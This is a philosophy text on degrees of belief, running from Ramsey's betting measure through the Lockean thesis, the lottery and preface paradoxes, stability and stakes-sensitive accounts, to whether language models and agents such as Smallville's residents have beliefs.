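In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Frank Ramsey measures credence by how much a person would give up to act on a belief or to check it, so nobody has to make the same choice repeatedly. His first example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one of the two roads is probably right and sees someone across the fields who would know. How far he would go out of his way to ask is a measure of his confidence in that road.

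Let r be the value of taking the right road and w the value of taking the wrong one, and let f(d) be the nuisance of a detour of length d. If the traveller asks, he ends up with r − f(d). If he doesn't ask and his credence in his chosen road is p, he can expect

p × r + (1 − p) × w

At the longest detour worth making, the two are equal, so

p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w)

Suppose the right road is worth 10 more to a traveler than the wrong one, and he would make a detour to ask directions only if its inconvenience were at most 3. Then his credence that he has chosen the right road is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. If he were more confident, he would only be willing to make a shorter detour.

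The same reasoning works for bets. Let β be a bet that pays a dollar if p is true and nothing otherwise. Elliott writes the measure as

P(p) = (U(β) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

where U is the utility someone attaches to each thing. If she values the bet two thirds of the way from nothing to a dollar, her credence in p is 2/3. With small sums, this is close to the familiar account on which her credence is the price she would pay for the bet.

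Ramsey was dissatisfied with betting prices as a measure of belief, because an extra pound means less to someone who already has plenty, and some people like or dislike betting whatever the odds. He needed a measure of utility that didn't depend on money or on credences, since credences were what he was trying to measure.

His solution starts with a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as whether a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers outcome A to outcome B, but doesn't mind whether she gets A on heads and B on tails or the other way round. Ramsey concludes that her credence in heads is 1/2. Now offer her a choice between these two gambles:

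- A on heads, D on tails
- B on heads, C on tails

If she is indifferent, then ½A + ½D = ½B + ½C, so A − B = C − D. This means she values the step from B to A exactly as much as the step from D to C. Enough such comparisons give a scale for her utilities, and the formula above then determines her credence in any other proposition.

Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel carried out the first step at Stanford in 1954, in an experiment with nineteen students on the value of money. Edwards had shown that people may distort even simple odds, so the experimenters couldn't assume that "heads" and "tails" would seem equally likely. They used a die with one nonsense syllable on three of its faces and another on the other three, and checked that the students didn't care which syllable they bet on.

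Ramsey's method still depends on the assumption that people act to maximise expected utility. He treated this as a useful approximation and knew that it doesn't fit everything people do. In a short postscript from 1929, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he stopped reading subjective probability as psychology and read it as a condition for being consistent with that theory of action. If that is all it is, the traveller can still use the formula to check which detours are consistent with his other choices, but it is less clear that the formula measures something in his mind.

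### The monk who wants nothing

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to defining credence in terms of bets or preferences. Some difficulties with bets are practical. A puritan may refuse to gamble at any price, however sure he is of winning. The offer of a bet can also interfere with what it is meant to measure. Someone may be confident that she won't gamble this week, but if she bets on it, she loses because the bet is itself gambling.

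Ramsey could avoid some of these by looking at preferences more broadly, so Eriksson and Hájek's best-known example is aimed at any account that ties credences to preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2, and who is "indifferent among all things". He has credences, but U($1) and U($0) are the same for him, so Ramsey's fraction becomes 0/0. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, which our best theory of rational belief and choice uses without defining it in other terms.

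Elliott, who defends Ramsey's approach, thinks it misses the point to object that even the monk would surely rather avoid a kick in the shins, so nobody could be that detached. On most theories of choice, even when people do have preferences, those preferences sometimes fit more than one set of credences. The two walkers with opposite tastes and opposite credences, who both step onto the pond, are a simple case.

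Elliott accepts that a person's actual preferences don't always settle her credences, but he doubts that many defenders of the approach thought they did. Ramsey called the degree of a belief a causal property of the belief, which suggests that he thought of beliefs as causes of preferences. Besides a person's present preferences, David Lewis considered how they would change if she learnt something new, and which credences would be reasonable for someone who had lived her life.

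To test Lewis's additions, Elliott imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, with the same upbringing and evidence but slightly different credences. Learning something new won't give either a preference, because they will still want nothing, and their lives don't distinguish them either. An interpretationist could say that there is no fact about what the monks' credences are, but it seems possible for Zee to be a little surer than Zed about the mountain.

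Elliott's own answer is to ask what the monks would prefer if their credences stayed the same and their desires changed. Suppose Zee's credence that the mountain is Everest is 0.9 and Zed's is 0.6. If both came to value money in the ordinary way, Zee would pay up to 90 cents for a dollar bet on Everest and Zed only 60. The test also separates the two walkers. If the one who wants a soaking, and whose credence that the ice will hold is only 0.1, had ordinary tastes, with a dry crossing worth 1, a soaking worth −5 and the path worth 0, the expected value of stepping out would be

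0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4

and she would take the path.

So the monk is disposed to bet although he has no wish to. A dispositionalist can say that his lack of desire keeps the disposition from showing, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. But this requires that his credences would stay the same if he came to want to bet. A man who suddenly wanted to be famous for having seen Everest might, through wishful thinking, become surer that he was looking at it, and his bets would then show his new credence.

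Elliott deals with this by appealing to internal structure. He describes a robot with one compartment in its head for beliefs and another for desires, and supposes that we can change one while holding the other fixed. We then identify each state of the belief compartment by all the preferences it would produce when combined with different desires. This makes him a functionalist about credence, and he admits that human brains will fit the picture only roughly. Someone who thinks that credences are only dispositions to respond, whatever the internal structure, can't hold the monk's credences fixed in this way. She has to say which changes in his desires would leave his credences unchanged, and it is hard to see how she could do that without mentioning credences.

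She could instead look for responses that don't depend on what the monk wants. If the clouds lifted and the mountain turned out to be K2, Zee would presumably be more surprised than Zed. David Christensen has argued against preference-based accounts on the ground that credences have other roles besides shaping preferences, and surprise seems a good example. But nobody has a scale on which a credence of 0.9 produces one amount of surprise and 0.6 another. Preferences do provide a scale, because a bet always falls some fraction of the way between its worst and best outcomes. Elliott thinks this is why it makes sense to give credences numbers between 0 and 1 at all.

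## How confident must someone be to count as believing?

Suppose we could measure the walker's credences exactly, and found that she is 90 per cent confident that the ice will hold. A natural proposal is that whether she believes it depends only on whether her confidence is above a *credence threshold*, the degree of confidence that separates belief from uncertainty. On this proposal, it doesn't matter how often she says yes or steps onto the pond.

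### The Lockean thesis

The American philosopher Richard Foley named this idea the *Lockean thesis* in 1992, after some remarks by John Locke. Writing cr(p) for a person's credence in p, and t for the threshold, it is:

she believes p if and only if cr(p) ≥ t

Some philosophers take this as a claim about what belief is, so that believing something is just being confident enough of it. Others take it only as a claim about reasonable people, whose beliefs and credences should match in this way even if they are separate states of mind.

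The threshold has to be above 0.5, or the walker would believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails. Keefe (2024) asks why it should be 0.75, say, and not 0.749, and points out that 1 is the only choice that isn't arbitrary. But if belief required a credence of 1, people would believe very little, because on the betting account of credence, someone who is certain that the ice will hold would stake her house on it to win a penny.

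Keefe thinks that talk of belief is vague and that some people are borderline believers. Foley also thought the confidence threshold for belief was vague. A vague threshold for credence is easier to accept than a vague cutoff for response frequencies, since the walker's credence, like her height, is a definite number before anyone decides where to draw the line.

So the arbitrariness of t isn't a decisive objection. The worse problems arise when someone has several beliefs at once.

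### A thousand tickets

Suppose t is 0.99, and the walker knows that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so she believes that it will lose. She believes the same about each of the other tickets. But her credence that one of the tickets will win is 1, so she believes that too. Her 1,001 beliefs can't all be true. This is the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961.

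Raising the threshold does not solve the lottery problem, because the problem returns in a larger lottery. Buchak explains in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* that it arises for any threshold t below 1 if there are more than 1/(1 − t) tickets. For a threshold of 0.99, 101 tickets are enough.

The paradox becomes a contradiction if we add the *conjunction rule*, which requires anyone who believes p and believes q to believe "p and q". Applying the rule a thousand times, the walker must believe that every ticket will lose and that one will win.

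The conjunction rule conflicts with the Lockean thesis in much smaller cases. Suppose the walker's credence that the ice will hold is 0.95, and so is her credence that her colleague will be at his desk when she arrives. If the two have nothing to do with each other, her credence that both are true is

0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

With a threshold of 0.95, she believes that the ice will hold and believes that her colleague will be there, but doesn't believe that both are true. If she had fourteen such beliefs, her credence that they are all true would be about 0.49, so she would think it slightly more likely than not that at least one was false.

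It is tempting to say that the walker doesn't really believe ticket 1 will lose, only that it very probably will. That is harder to say about the *preface paradox*, which D. C. Makinson published in 1965. A historian has written a book containing 1,000 claims. She has checked them all carefully, and her credence in each is 0.995. If the claims are independent, her credence that the book contains no mistakes is

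0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

Her credence that the book contains at least one mistake is therefore about 0.993. With a threshold of 0.99, she believes every claim in the book, and she also believes that some mistakes must remain, as authors often say in their prefaces. Both attitudes seem sensible. If we denied that she believes the claims she has checked and published, we would have to deny most other people's beliefs too.

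### Giving up the conjunction rule

Foley kept the threshold and dropped the conjunction rule. On his view, the historian can reasonably believe each of her claims without believing that they are all true.

One worry is that this makes contradictions harmless. Normally, someone shown that three of her beliefs can't all be true has to give one up. A Lockean can explain why this way of arguing works for small groups of beliefs. With a threshold of 0.99, each belief has at most a 0.01 chance of being false. If a group of beliefs can't all be true, those chances must add up to at least 1, so the group must have at least 100 members. Someone with consistent credences therefore can't have just three beliefs that meet the threshold but can't all be true.

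There is also a positive argument for tolerating the larger contradictions. Suppose that a true belief is worth 1, a false belief costs 99, and having no belief either way is worth 0. If someone's credence in p is c, the expected value of believing it is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × 99

which is at least 0 when c is at least 0.99. The threshold now has a source, in how much worse it is to be wrong than it is good to be right. The walker's beliefs about the lottery also do well by this standard. Whichever ticket wins, 1,000 of them are true and one is false, for a total of 901. If she had no beliefs about individual tickets and believed only that one would win, she would score 1.

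*Lockean Beliefs, Dutch Books, and Scoring Systems* (2021) uses a scoring system of this general kind to characterise the sets of beliefs that fit the Lockean thesis. It also characterises them separately, by the bets that go with full belief. In our example, believing p would mean being disposed to accept a bet that wins a dollar if p is true and loses 99 if it is false. The walker would make 901 dollars from her lottery beliefs. But if the lottery had only 50 tickets, and she still believed that each would lose and that one would win, she would win 50 bets, lose one, and be 49 dollars down whatever happened. A Lockean wouldn't have those beliefs, because her credence that a given ticket would lose would be only 0.98.

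This gives an exact threshold only if there is an exact ratio between how bad a false belief is and how good a true one is. If a false belief is 98 times as bad as a true one is good, instead of 99 times, the threshold falls from 0.99 to about 0.9899, and it is hard to see what could make either figure the correct one.

Another drawback concerns what believers are disposed to do. A Lockean can still expect them to agree to whatever follows from a single belief, because nothing that follows from p can be less likely than p. But the historian could say yes to each of her 1,000 claims and then no when asked whether they were all true. That may be the right response to a book, though it is stranger for the walker to say yes about the ice, yes about her colleague, and "I'm not sure" about both together.

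### Beliefs that survive new evidence

Hannes Leitgeb tried to keep both the threshold and the conjunction rule in *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014). He proposed that a reasonable person believes something if her credence in it is high and *stable*, meaning that it would stay high if she learnt anything compatible with what she believes. "High" can mean above 0.5.

Suppose the walker distinguishes three possibilities. The ice may hold without cracking (credence 0.6), crack but still support her (0.25), or break (0.15). A proposition is then a set of these possibilities. For example, "she will stay dry" is the set containing the first two, so her credence in it is 0.85.

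To test whether a set is stable, we imagine the worst news that doesn't rule it out. This news eliminates every possibility in the set except the least likely one, and none of the possibilities outside it. If m is the credence of that least likely member and o is the total credence of everything outside, her new credence in the set is

m / (m + o)

This is above 0.5 exactly when m is greater than o.

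| Possibilities in the set | Credence | Least likely member | Total outside | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Cracks | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | No |
| Breaks | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |
| Holds or cracks | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Holds or breaks | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | No |
| Cracks or breaks | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.60 | No |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | Yes |

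"Holds or cracks" is stable because, if the walker learnt that the ice wouldn't hold without cracking, her credence in it would be 0.25/0.40, or 0.625. The same news would reduce her credence in "holds or breaks" from 0.75 to 0.375.

On Leitgeb's theory, the walker's strongest belief must be one of the three stable sets, and she believes whatever follows from it. If her strongest belief is that the ice will hold without cracking, she believes exactly the propositions in which her credence is at least 0.6. If her strongest belief is that she will stay dry, the threshold is 0.85. Otherwise the threshold is 1, and she believes only what she is certain of. In each case, her credence in any conjunction of her beliefs also meets the threshold.

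Other thresholds don't work. At a threshold of 0.7, she would believe "holds or cracks" and "holds or breaks". Together these imply that the ice will hold without cracking, but she would not believe that because her credence in it is only 0.6.

So the theory explains why some thresholds are better than others, which neither the Lockean thesis nor the scoring argument does. But it doesn't determine a single threshold. The theory allows the walker to be bold, cautious or very cautious, and any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.6 would give her the same beliefs.

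A more serious problem is that the result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose somebody in another town is about to toss a fair coin, and the walker starts to distinguish heads from tails. Each of her three possibilities splits into two equal halves, with credences of 0.3, 0.3, 0.125, 0.125, 0.075 and 0.075. Her credence that the ice will hold without cracking is still 0.6, but it is now divided between two possibilities with credences of 0.3 each, which is less than the 0.4 she gives to the rest. "She will stay dry" also fails, since its least likely possibilities have credences of 0.125, which is less than the 0.15 outside it. The only stable set left is the set of all six possibilities, so the threshold has to be 1. She can therefore no longer believe anything about the ice that she isn't certain of, even though she has learnt nothing new about it.

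Leitgeb uses the same feature to answer the lottery problem. If the walker treats each ticket's winning as a separate possibility, no set that leaves out a ticket is stable, so she doesn't believe that ticket 1 will lose. If she asks only whether ticket 1 will win, there are two possibilities, with probabilities 0.001 and 0.999, and she can believe that it will lose. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on the question in this way. Perhaps it does when the question is about the lottery itself, but it is odd for a coin in another town to affect what someone believes about a pond.

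The theory does not help the historian either. If she believed all 1,000 of her claims, the conjunction rule would require her to believe that the book has no mistakes, and her credence in that is 0.007. Anyone who keeps both the rule and a threshold above 0.5 therefore has to deny that she believes all 1,000.

### Is believing just thinking something likely?

John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre put the threshold much lower. In *Belief is weak* (2016), they argue that believing a proposition, in the everyday sense, only requires thinking it likely. They think asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence, whereas many philosophers had assumed that whatever entitles someone to believe a thing also entitles her to assert it.

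Ordinary speech gives them some support. We can say "I believe the ice will hold, but I'm not sure", whereas "The ice will hold, but I'm not sure it will" sounds wrong. "Believe" and "think" also differ from words for strong attitudes when we add "not". If the walker says "I don't think the ice will hold", we take her to mean that she thinks it won't, a pattern linguists call *neg-raising*. But we don't take "I'm not certain the ice will hold" to mean that she is certain it won't.

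Some defenders of weak belief hold that a person can believe something even when her credence in it is below 0.5. Suppose three horses are running, and someone's credences that they will win are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. It seems natural for her to say that she thinks the first horse will win, although she thinks it more likely that it won't. Whether she believes it would then depend on how the horse compares with its rivals, so no fixed threshold could be right. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* argues that the view has difficulty with beliefs in conditionals, such as the belief that the first horse will win if it rains.

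In *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, Clarke replies that English has several other expressions for attributing belief, none of which pass the tests for weakness that "believe" and "think" are supposed to pass. "Convinced" seems to be one of these, since a walker who isn't convinced that the ice will hold needn't be convinced that it won't. So even if the verb "believe" stands for a weak attitude, the everyday concept of belief need not be weak.

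The dispute is partly about which attitude should be called belief. A low threshold may suit "I believe" when it is a hedge, but it suits the philosophers' use less well, where believing something means taking it to be true. Someone who takes it to be true that the ice will hold has settled the question, at least for now, while a credence of 0.55 would leave it open. A low threshold also makes the lottery paradox easier to produce. If believing requires only a credence above 0.5, three tickets are enough, because each has a two-in-three chance of losing.

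### When more is at stake

Perhaps philosophers have failed to find the right threshold because it varies with the situation. Ross and Schroeder's *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2011) discusses two cases that make this plausible. Hannah has put three sandwiches in the fridge and told Sarah that the almond butter one is on the right. In the first case, a friend without allergies asks for almond butter, and Sarah points to the sandwich on the right and says that's the one. In the second, the visitor is Sarah's nephew Algernon, for whom peanut butter would be fatal. One of the other sandwiches is peanut butter, and Sarah can't tell it from the almond butter by looking, so she gives him tuna.

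Sarah has the same evidence in both cases, but it is natural to say that she knows which sandwich is which only in the first. Several philosophers explain this by saying that knowledge requires belief, and that belief requires enough confidence to make it reasonable to act as if the proposition were true. How much that is depends on the choice. If acting on p gains g when p is true and loses l when it is false, it is worthwhile when

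cr(p) > l / (g + l)

If giving Sarah's friend the wrong sandwich would be nine times as bad as giving her the right one would be good, the threshold is 0.9. For Sarah's nephew Algernon, who only slightly prefers almond butter to tuna, the loss might be 999,999 times the gain, which makes the threshold 0.999999. If Sarah's credence is 0.99 throughout, then when her friend is there she believes that the almond butter sandwich is on the right, but when Algernon is there she doesn't.

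Brian Weatherson proposed a more general version in 2005. Roughly, someone believes p if taking p as given wouldn't change any of her preferences among the relevant actions. This explains how someone can have credence 0.999 that her lottery ticket will lose without believing that it will. She prefers keeping the ticket to throwing it away, but she would have no preference if she took it as given that the ticket would lose.

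These accounts give a threshold for each choice that is as exact as the gains and losses involved. But people face many choices, and for any credence below 1 we can invent a bet too risky to be worth taking. If every possible choice counted, belief would require certainty again. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, whose view of belief Ross and Schroeder read in this way, refer to "all relevant" actions, and Weatherson likewise restricts his test to an appropriate class. The exact threshold therefore depends on which choices count as relevant, and nobody has specified that exactly.

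Sarah also seems to gain and lose beliefs too easily. She stops believing something about a sandwich when Algernon arrives and believes it again when he goes home, even though her view of what is in the fridge hasn't changed.

The stakes may also be moral. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, quote a case about a man who manages not to drink at a reception, but goes home with wine on his sleeve because the speaker spilled it. His wife smells it, and he can see that she thinks he has started drinking again. Her evidence is good, but it would hurt him to learn that she believed it. Quanbeck and Worsnip agree that practical considerations can shift a kind of threshold for belief, though not quite in the way that earlier writers thought. They draw on *permissivism*, the view that the same evidence can make more than one attitude reasonable. A permissivist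 can say that the wife could reasonably either believe that he has been drinking or suspend judgement, and that the harm of a false suspicion is a reason to suspend judgement even if it doesn't weaken her evidence.

Fantl and McGrath object to a fixed threshold for a different reason. Suppose the threshold is 0.98 and someone has a credence of 0.99 in p, which turns out to be false. If a friend tells her that she was wrong, she can fairly reply that she "took no stand" and only thought p very likely. But anyone who *believes* a falsehood is wrong about it. Ross and Schroeder agree, and argue that the objection also applies to a threshold that moves with the stakes, since Sarah could make the same reply whether the threshold is 0.9 or 0.999999.

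A Lockean might answer that people do say "you were wrong" to someone who was 99 per cent sure. Whether that is fair seems to depend on how she acted. If she told everyone that the ice would hold and made no other plans, "I only thought it very likely" sounds like an excuse, but it sounds true if she brought a rope in case the ice broke.

### Eighty per cent of the blue buses

Buchak argues that no threshold can be right, whether fixed or moving, because a reasonable person may believe one thing but not another that she is more confident about.

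In a well-known legal example, a blue bus hits a car at night. The Blue Bus Company runs 80 per cent of the blue buses in the city, and another company runs the rest. There is no other evidence, so a reasonable credence that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company is 0.8. Buchak compares this with an accident involving a green bus. Two companies run equal numbers of green buses, but an eyewitness who is right 75 per cent of the time says the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company. Here a reasonable credence is only 0.75.

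Most courts would not find against the Blue Bus Company on the statistics alone, but a court might well find against the Green Bus Company. Buchak thinks we can likewise reasonably believe that the Green Bus Company's bus hit the car, but not that the Blue Bus Company's did, although the stakes are the same. Anyone who thinks 0.75 is too low for belief can raise both figures, for example to a 95 per cent share of the buses and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time.

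In her other main example, a phone is stolen when only Jake and Barbara are in the room, and men are stipulated to be ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake took it should be 10/11, or about 0.91, so if you had to bet, you should bet on him. But if you accused him, he could fairly object that you had no evidence about him in particular. If instead men and women were equally likely to steal phones, and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time said he took it, you could reasonably believe that he did, even though your credence would be slightly lower.

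One might suspect that credences based on statistics are more fragile, and require a *resilient* credence for belief. Buchak tests this by adding a new witness to each bus case, who is right 75 per cent of the time and names the other company. The credence about the blue bus becomes

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) ≈ 0.57

while the credence about the green bus falls to 0.5. The statistical credence is still the higher of the two. She suggests that the real difference is one of cause and effect. If Jake had not taken the phone, the witness probably wouldn't have said that he did, but he would still have been a man. Credences alone don't generally reveal which evidence is connected to the facts in this way.

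Buchak's examples are about what people should believe, but a Lockean can't dismiss them for that reason. If believing that Jake took the phone is just having a high credence that he did, it can't be reasonable to have the credence and unreasonable to have the belief.

A better reply is that accusing Jake would be unfair, but believing that he did it would be reasonable, provided you kept it to yourself. Buchak does think that our practice of blaming people and holding them responsible depends on belief, but she also has an example in which nobody is accused of anything. Kelly, a contestant in a game show, believes that she won't win the prize, with a credence of 0.95, because a rival who hates her will choose the winner. She then learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will decide it instead. Her credence that she won't win rises to 0.99, yet Buchak says that she stops believing it and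 believes only that she almost certainly won't win. This is less convincing than the phone example, and Buchak offers another version, involving guilt, for readers who are torn about it.

### Taking something as true

Kelly would reason differently after the change. While she expects her rival to choose, she can plan her evening on the assumption that she won't win. Once there is a lottery, she may make some small allowance in her plans for winning the prize. Ross and Schroeder think this is the difference between belief and high credence. On their *reasoning disposition account*, believing p involves an automatic disposition to treat p as true in one's reasoning.

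In one of their examples, Renzo has to return a DVD before the shop closes or pay a $5 fine. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has a 50 percent chance of skipping his stop. He calculates that the Broadway train will cost him $4.50 on average, counting the fine, and takes the express.

Renzo has ignored many possibilities, such as the station's scanner rejecting his ticket, so that he has to buy another. If he had included a 0.0001 chance of this, the average costs would have been 4.5002 dollars for the Broadway train and 3.0003 for the express. He would have made the same choice, and so acted as if the scanner would accept his ticket, but he wouldn't have treated this as true in his reasoning. On Ross and Schroeder's account, reasoning this way doesn't manifest a belief that the scanner will work, however high his credence is.

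People need beliefs of this kind because they can't consider every possibility. If Renzo tried to consider muggings, late trains and fare changes, the shop would close before he decided. But the disposition also has to be *defeasible*, meaning that something can override it. Sarah may normally treat it as true that the almond butter sandwich is on the right, but stop doing so when a mistake would kill her nephew. She can still have the belief, because the danger only keeps the disposition from showing.

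Ross and Schroeder argue that no credence threshold could capture the disposition to treat a proposition as true. They imagine Quirin, who treats a proposition as true if his credence in it is between 0.99 and 0.999999. If his credence is higher than that but still below 1, he treats the proposition as extremely probable instead. Suppose he believes something at 0.995. On any threshold view, he would still believe it if his credence rose to 0.9999999, but he would no longer be disposed to treat it as true. So if belief is credence that reaches a threshold, it doesn't essentially involve this disposition. A Lockean could accept that conclusion and say that belief and the disposition go together in nearly everyone.

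Weatherson (2024) has moved in the same direction. In *Knowledge*, he calls it a mistake to have identified beliefs with something computed from the outputs of deliberation, and he now looks at its inputs instead. Wimmer (2021), by contrast, argues that someone can believe a thing without having any such disposition. That must be right if belief is as weak as Hawthorne and his colleagues think, since people who merely think it likely that the ice will hold often don't rely on its holding.

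The account handles well the examples that trouble the threshold views. The walker may give each lottery ticket a 0.999 chance of losing and still never plan as if any one of them will lose. You may bet on Jake's guilt without treating it as settled. The historian can take each of her claims for granted when working on the chapter that contains it, but not when a publisher asks whether to budget for corrections.

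Ross and Schroeder give no cutoff for how reliably a believer must treat p as true. Their word "defeasibly" allows for exceptions, which we have to judge case by case, as Schwitzgebel does with excuses. If Renzo ignores the scanner on seven journeys out of ten and worries about it on the other three, though no more is at stake on those, we can't tell from his credence of 0.9999 whether he believes that it will work.

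## Do dispositional accounts imply that language models have beliefs?

A *large language model* is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. If someone tells a model that the ice on a pond is ten centimetres thick and asks whether it will hold a walker, the model will usually answer yes. It will also agree that the ice should hold her small daughter. Both responses were among those listed for the walker's own belief. If believing only means being ready to give such responses, the model seems to believe that the ice will hold.

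### A party in Smallville

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses *language agents*, programs that add a memory and a planning routine to a language model. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a file of English sentences recording what it has observed. The program passes the important sentences to a language model, which writes the resident's plan for the next day. One resident started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met everyone in town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into the plan.

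Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two kinds of dispositionalist. *Narrow dispositionalists*, such as Marcus and Stalnaker, hold that a belief consists of dispositions to act and to enter other mental states, for instance by drawing a conclusion. *Wide dispositionalists*, such as Schwitzgebel, also include dispositions to have conscious experiences.

On a narrow account, the resident believes that the party is on Valentine's Day if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if the party were on that day. It seems to have that disposition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the best candidate for this belief is the state of having the right sentence in the memory file. A strict dispositionalist would call the sentence the mechanism behind the belief, as she did with whatever is inside Rudolfo the alien, but she would agree that the resident has the belief. Goldstein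 and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable narrow account implies that language agents have beliefs.

That seems right, but narrow accounts are easy to satisfy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on Stalnaker's or Marcus's theory, even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs, provided its responses to changes around it promote its goal. A program that has learnt to steer a dot through a maze might then believe that the exit is on the left. Anyone who finds this absurd can treat it as a reason to reject narrow dispositionalism.

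Dennett can exclude the dot because he attributes beliefs to a system only when doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A programmer can explain the dot's movements quite easily without mentioning beliefs. Without mentioning the party, it would be much harder to explain why the Smallville resident had all those conversations in one day.

Wide dispositionalism gives a less definite answer. If the resident has no experiences, it isn't disposed to feel surprise when nobody comes to the party, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that on Schwitzgebel's view it is at most a borderline believer. Unlike Juliet's, its words and actions may agree perfectly, but it would lack a whole category of dispositions. Cohen took belief to be a disposition to *feel* that something is true, so on his view a system without feelings has no beliefs.

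Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires experience. They argue that if an advanced alien species visited us, we could know that its members had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could answer that we would know only that the aliens were close enough to ordinary believers for our purposes. I find the alien example persuasive against Cohen, but it does little to weaken Schwitzgebel's account, which already allows people to match the stereotype to different extents.

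### Predicting a chatbot

A plain chatbot keeps no written record of its day, but Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), make an interpretationist case that it can still have beliefs. They require only that treating a system as a rational believer predicts its actions "sufficiently well" (quoted in Smolin and Wilder, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026). According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman propose that in any one conversation the chatbot wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that its instructions may give it further goals.

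Suppose a father tells a chatbot that the ice on his pond is two centimetres thick and asks for help planning a skating party on it. We can predict that the chatbot will warn him not to use the pond, and perhaps suggest a rink, by attributing to it the belief that the ice is too thin and the desire that nobody gets hurt. Someone could in principle make the same prediction by working through the billions of numbers in the model, as Dennett's Martians would.

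Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe choosing between explanations as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. We could explain why a woman bought a cup of coffee by describing her cells, but this would be far more complicated than saying that she wanted coffee, and not accurate enough to justify the added complexity.

A sceptic may offer a different simple explanation, that the model writes what people in its training text would have written, but this explanation also relies on a belief. Nobody in the training text was discussing this father's pond, so to predict the warning, the sceptic has to ask what a helpful person would write after learning that the ice was two centimetres thick. That person would believe that the ice was thin. The sceptic assigns this belief to an imaginary person and not to the machine.

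Goldstein and Lederman's phrase "sufficiently well" leaves open how many wrong predictions are too many. Interpretationists have the same trouble with human beings.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach a similar conclusion without using a theory of belief. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they start from ordinary observations, such as "ChatGPT answers questions", and defend them as literally true. They argue that one mental capacity brings others with it, so a system that answers questions knows things and therefore has beliefs. They start from the behaviour that a dispositionalist would cite, but they do not argue for dispositionalism.

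The argument's weak point is the word "answers". A museum recording answers questions when visitors press a button, but it knows nothing. If "answers" means more than producing suitable words, critics will deny that chatbots answer questions in that sense. The argument also assumes that knowing something implies believing it, which the survey answers about Kate and her history exam give some reason to doubt.

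Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is more cautious. He thinks the word "belief" is naturally used to make sense of creatures that find things out by interacting with the world. A simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water. But he thinks caution gradually becomes less necessary as developers add cameras and other ways for a system to discover that it was wrong. In dispositional terms, a chatbot's responses about the pond are nearly all verbal, like most people's responses about Hannibal, whereas a robot might also test the ice with a pole.

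### Do the words mean anything?

If a chatbot's responses are mostly words, it matters whether the words have any meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they have none:

1. A speaker's words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

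To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false. If so, her intention determines what she said, even when her listeners have good reason to understand her differently.

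They extend the point to words that don't seem ambiguous. Any string of sounds could have meant something else under different conventions, and speakers' intentions determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car in British English, and Sita's intention determines which variety she is speaking. For the second premise, they argue that a model trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to, so it can't intend to refer to them.

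If they are right, a model that outputs "yes" hasn't agreed to anything, and none of its verbal responses count toward belief. Language models would then have no beliefs under Carnap's 1947 analysis, which counted only assent.

Dispositionalists will mostly object to the second premise. If being disposed to act in the right ways is enough for having beliefs and desires, it may be enough for having intentions too, so we can't assume that a model lacks them. But if we can infer the model's intentions from its output only because we have already read that output as meaningful English, we have assumed what Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny. Donald Davidson's version of interpretationism avoids this problem by having the interpreter work out what a speaker means and what she believes at the same time. However, several combinations of meaning and belief may then fit the same output, just as two walkers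 with opposite tastes and credences stepped onto the same pond.

Some of an agent's responses, such as deleting one file and keeping another, have the same effect whatever anyone meant by the command. Under Stalnaker's definition, we can ask which beliefs would make deleting that file a good way for the agent to get what it wants. So the argument is a much stronger objection to accounts that rely on assent than to accounts that rely on action.

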